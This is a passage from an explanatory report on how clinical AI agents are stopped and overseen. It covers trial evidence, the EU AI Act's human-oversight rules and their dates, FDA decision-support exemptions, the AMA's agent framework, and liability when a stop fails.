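The red warning may not have caused the whole improvement. Clinicians also saw yellow advice, and Penda actively encouraged them to use the tool. Some may have written more careful notes because they knew software would check them. Measuring the effect of the interruption would require a comparison group that was offered the same red advice but could continue without opening it.

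### Has any study isolated the effect of the stop?

The Pennsylvania trial of the warfarin block didn't establish whether the block made patients better off, but it came closest to doing so because its comparison group ordered the same two drugs without the block.

| System | Who or what raised the concern | What happened next | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | A system of several agents | A physician took over the request | None, only physicians' opinions of its decisions |
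| AI Consult, Kenya | One language model | The clinician had to read the advice | Clinicians without the tool |
| Sentinel, home monitoring | One agent with 21 tools | Nothing, because the readings were old | Clinicians' ratings |
| Warfarin block, Pennsylvania | One fixed rule | The software blocked the order | A pharmacist's phone call |

None of these studies shows what freezing an order adds when agents disagree. A trial could test this by giving two groups the same agents, trigger and message to a physician. In one group the order would wait for the physician's decision, and in the other it would go ahead while the physician reviewed it. The researchers would have to count harm from both late and wrong treatment, and exclude drugs for which either kind of harm could be severe.

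Such a trial would need many more patients than Utah's first phase appears to have had. If 2% of patients were harmed when the flagged renewal went ahead and 1% when it was held, researchers would need about 2,300 flagged requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the system flagged 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, they would need roughly 16,500 requests in all.

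## What do law and professional guidance require of the stop?

A hospital may have a legal duty to be able to stop its agents, regardless of the evidence for freezing orders. The European Union's AI Act includes such a duty, although it doesn't apply to clinical systems yet. US federal law has no general equivalent, so the main question there is whether the software counts as a medical device. The American Medical Association (AMA) has published a voluntary framework for clinical agents.

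### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rules on human oversight as they stood on 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

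As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

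For the 71-year-old woman on warfarin, overriding means her physician can choose another antibiotic even if every agent prefers trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Interrupting means someone can halt the agents before they send the order.

Article 14 doesn't define "safe state", but the term rules out some crude designs, such as an insulin pump whose stop button just cuts off the insulin.

The article gives people the power to stop a system, but it doesn't expressly require a trigger that makes the system stop itself and call someone when agents disagree or risk is too high. There is a good argument that agents acting without prior approval need such a trigger anyway, because oversight has to be effective and match the system's autonomy, and a stop button does little if nobody knows when to press it. A provider could reply that staff watching a dashboard are enough. No court has decided between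 these readings, because the article isn't in force for these systems.

The wording on automation bias is weak. The provider has to enable staff to "remain aware" of this bias, but the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not change what they do. A warning on the release screen might satisfy this one clause without changing any decision.

Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Some exceptions apply to policing and border control. The article doesn't set a number of reviewers for a medical order.

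### Which clinical systems does it cover, and from when?

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways for an AI system to become high-risk. One applies if the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Those laws include the regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that the vast majority of AI medical devices, including decision-support software, need such an assessment. Software that proposes an antibiotic for a particular patient would probably need one too.

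A system can also be classed as high-risk if its use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency patient triage. The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the draft also puts systems that infer a patient's health from signals such as an ECG on this list, as a form of biometric categorisation.

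A system can avoid high-risk status under Annex III if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. EU data protection law counts the automated evaluation of a person's health as profiling, so a triage agent would probably not qualify.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

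| Clinical system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Emergency triage and other uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Appointment booking and similar office work | Usually not at all |

A triage agent may also be a medical device. The amendment specifies that the provider of such an agent should follow the assessment procedure for devices, but doesn't expressly state which of the two dates applies. A careful provider would plan for the earlier date.

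If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a prescribing system in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may matter for some public hospitals. Device law still applies in the meantime.

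### Could medical devices leave the AI Act?

Article 14 in its present form may never apply to medical devices. The amendment requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal or better protection. In those areas, the Commission may limit several of the Act's duties, including human oversight, as long as overall protection doesn't fall.

A larger change is pending, which the Commission proposed in December 2025. It would move medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of product laws, and the Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent, according to Osborne Clarke. The May 2026 Omnibus agreement did not move devices, but the proposal remained part of a separate reform of device law. In September, Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could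 take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament is due to vote on it in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

How much protection patients would lose depends on what replaced the Act's rules. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, writes that the move would have transferred the AI requirements into device law. The Omnibus did something similar for machinery, moving it to the other part of the list and ordering the Commission to write matching safety requirements by August 2028. A hospital might notice little difference if device law gained an equivalent of Article 14 on the day of the move, but any delay would leave agents with no explicit stop requirement until the equivalent took effect.

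Even if devices stay in the Act, providers may have trouble finding an assessor. Team-NB complains that lawmakers let almost two years pass without enabling countries to approve assessment bodies for AI. The Omnibus also creates a category of expertise for emerging technologies, which explicitly includes agentic AI, so a body that can assess an X-ray model may not be approved to assess a team of agents.

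### When does the FDA regulate decision-support software?

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a device such as an ECG machine.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
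- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows what the agency is likely to enforce.

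A warning about the 71-year-old's antibiotic could meet the fourth condition if it named the interaction and showed her INR, the guideline and any missing results, because her physician could check all of these. An uncertainty score of 0.47 alone would give the physician nothing to check. The condition concerns whether a professional can review the basis for an answer, and physicians may still accept the answer without doing so.

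A stop that needs an urgent response is less likely to qualify for the exemption, and so more likely to need FDA oversight. The FDA considers a clinician facing a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning independently. An alarm that predicts sepsis within the hour is therefore likely to be a device, while advice about a prescription that can wait until evening may not be.

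The exemption covers software that supports a health professional's decision. An agent that sends an order to the pharmacy without approval falls outside it, because no professional has a recommendation to review. Software that advises patients directly also falls outside the exemption, and a state arrangement such as Utah's agreement with Doctronic can't change the federal definition.

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so in one system, an agent that shows a physician the warfarin interaction might be exempt while another that reads ECG signals is a device. HetMedAgent, which has specialist agents for ECG and ultrasound, and FRAC-MAS, which reads X-rays, would both fail the first condition for exemption if a company sold them for clinical use.

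Before the January revision, the FDA treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device. It now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This might cover a draft that recommends the only suitable antibiotic, but the physician would still need to be able to see why the system left out the alternatives.

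None of these conditions requires a stop. They determine whether the FDA can demand evidence of safety. A company whose software is exempt can still be sued if the software harms someone.

### The AMA's framework for clinical agents

On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Kallur and a co-author summarise the framework in the National Law Review.

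Under the framework, a hospital should first define the agent's function by identifying its task, intended use, patients and clinical setting. For the 71-year-old's system, "helps with prescriptions" would be too vague, but "checks new antibiotics for adults living at home, including those on warfarin" would be specific enough for the hospital to know what to test.

Under evidence and risk, the hospital evaluates performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and whether the evidence fits its patients, with closer scrutiny where failure would do more harm. If a system had been tested mainly on healthy adults with bladder infections, the hospital would have little reason to let it make decisions for a patient with weak kidneys.

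Under authority and oversight, the hospital defines what the agent may do and which people or institutions must supervise it. Rules for stopping the agent belong under this topic. For example, the hospital might let the agent draft any antibiotic order but not send those for patients on warfarin. The AMA wants hospitals to revisit both this topic and the evidence frequently, so if the agent repeatedly misses drug interactions, the hospital should reduce what it may do.

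The AMA would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

The October framework, which allows an agent's authority to grow with the evidence, is in slight tension with the American Medical Association's own June policy. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* reports that physicians and medical students voted for AI to be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The two are compatible if a physician always keeps the final decision, but a hospital that wanted agents to send orders on their own could cite the October framework, and its critics could cite the June policy.

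### Who is responsible when the stop fails?

Some of the basic legal rules are settled. Physicians owe their patients reasonable care, hospitals can be liable for their employees and for their own negligence, and manufacturers can be liable for defective products. The EU's revised product liability rules expressly include software and cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It is much less clear how a court would divide responsibility for a clinical agent. The AMA's four criteria are a professional body's opinion, but they resemble questions courts already ask about negligence.

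Suppose no stop was triggered, the antibiotic went to the pharmacy and the 71-year-old bled. Responsibility depends mostly on what caused the failure. If the developer left the drug off its interaction list, the developer controlled the fault. If the hospital raised the threshold to reduce its physicians' workload, it made that choice and could have known the risk. A physician who never saw the case had little chance to prevent the harm, although that physician's responsibility is more complicated if the order went out under their name. The pharmacist may share responsibility, since checking for interactions is part of the job.

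In another version, the system freezes the order at 18:00 and pages a physician whose shift has ended. Nobody answers, and by morning the infection has spread. The trigger worked, so the obvious first thing to examine is the hospital's call list. The AI Act will require hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That duty isn't among those the Commission may limit for medical devices. The developer could be partly at fault if the software waited indefinitely and the developer left this out of the instructions. If a physician had accepted the case at 18:10 and then forgotten it, that physician would bear much more of the responsibility, which is a good reason to log acceptance separately from delivery of the page.

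The physician is in the weakest legal position after releasing a harmful order. Courts generally ask what a reasonably careful physician would have done, and "the software recommended it" is unlikely to be a sufficient answer if the screen showed the warfarin and the interaction. But if the handover left out the warfarin, or the hospital sent the physician 20 cases in an hour, the physician had the authority to decide but little practical ability to decide well. Under the AMA's criteria, the developer or the hospital should then carry a larger share of the responsibility. Toro-Tobon and colleagues warn in the BMJ that human review shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. Their warning applies most strongly when a physician releases a harmful order, because the log will show the physician's name beside the release.

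A contract between the developer and the hospital can settle which of them pays the other, but it doesn't normally bind the patient.

### What the texts leave to the hospital

Article 14 contains no threshold for calling a physician, no response time and no rule for what the system does if nobody answers. The FDA's guidance on decision support covers which software is a device, so it doesn't specify these either. The AMA's framework, as Kallur describes it, calls for hospitals to define authority and oversight but gives no numbers.

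Some of this is sensible, since the right values differ from one drug to another. But none of the three texts even requires a time limit, which would be easier to write than the limit itself. European standards may eventually add detail. The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to request standards that fit both the AI Act and product law, and the Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the two.

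Until then, a hospital has to write its own rules, which can carry legal weight. If its protocol requires staff to call a second physician after 30 minutes and the log shows that nobody called one for six hours, a patient's lawyer can use the protocol as evidence of negligence. Some hospitals may therefore prefer vague rules, but they would then have to explain in court why an order for a patient on warfarin could wait all night with nobody responsible for it.
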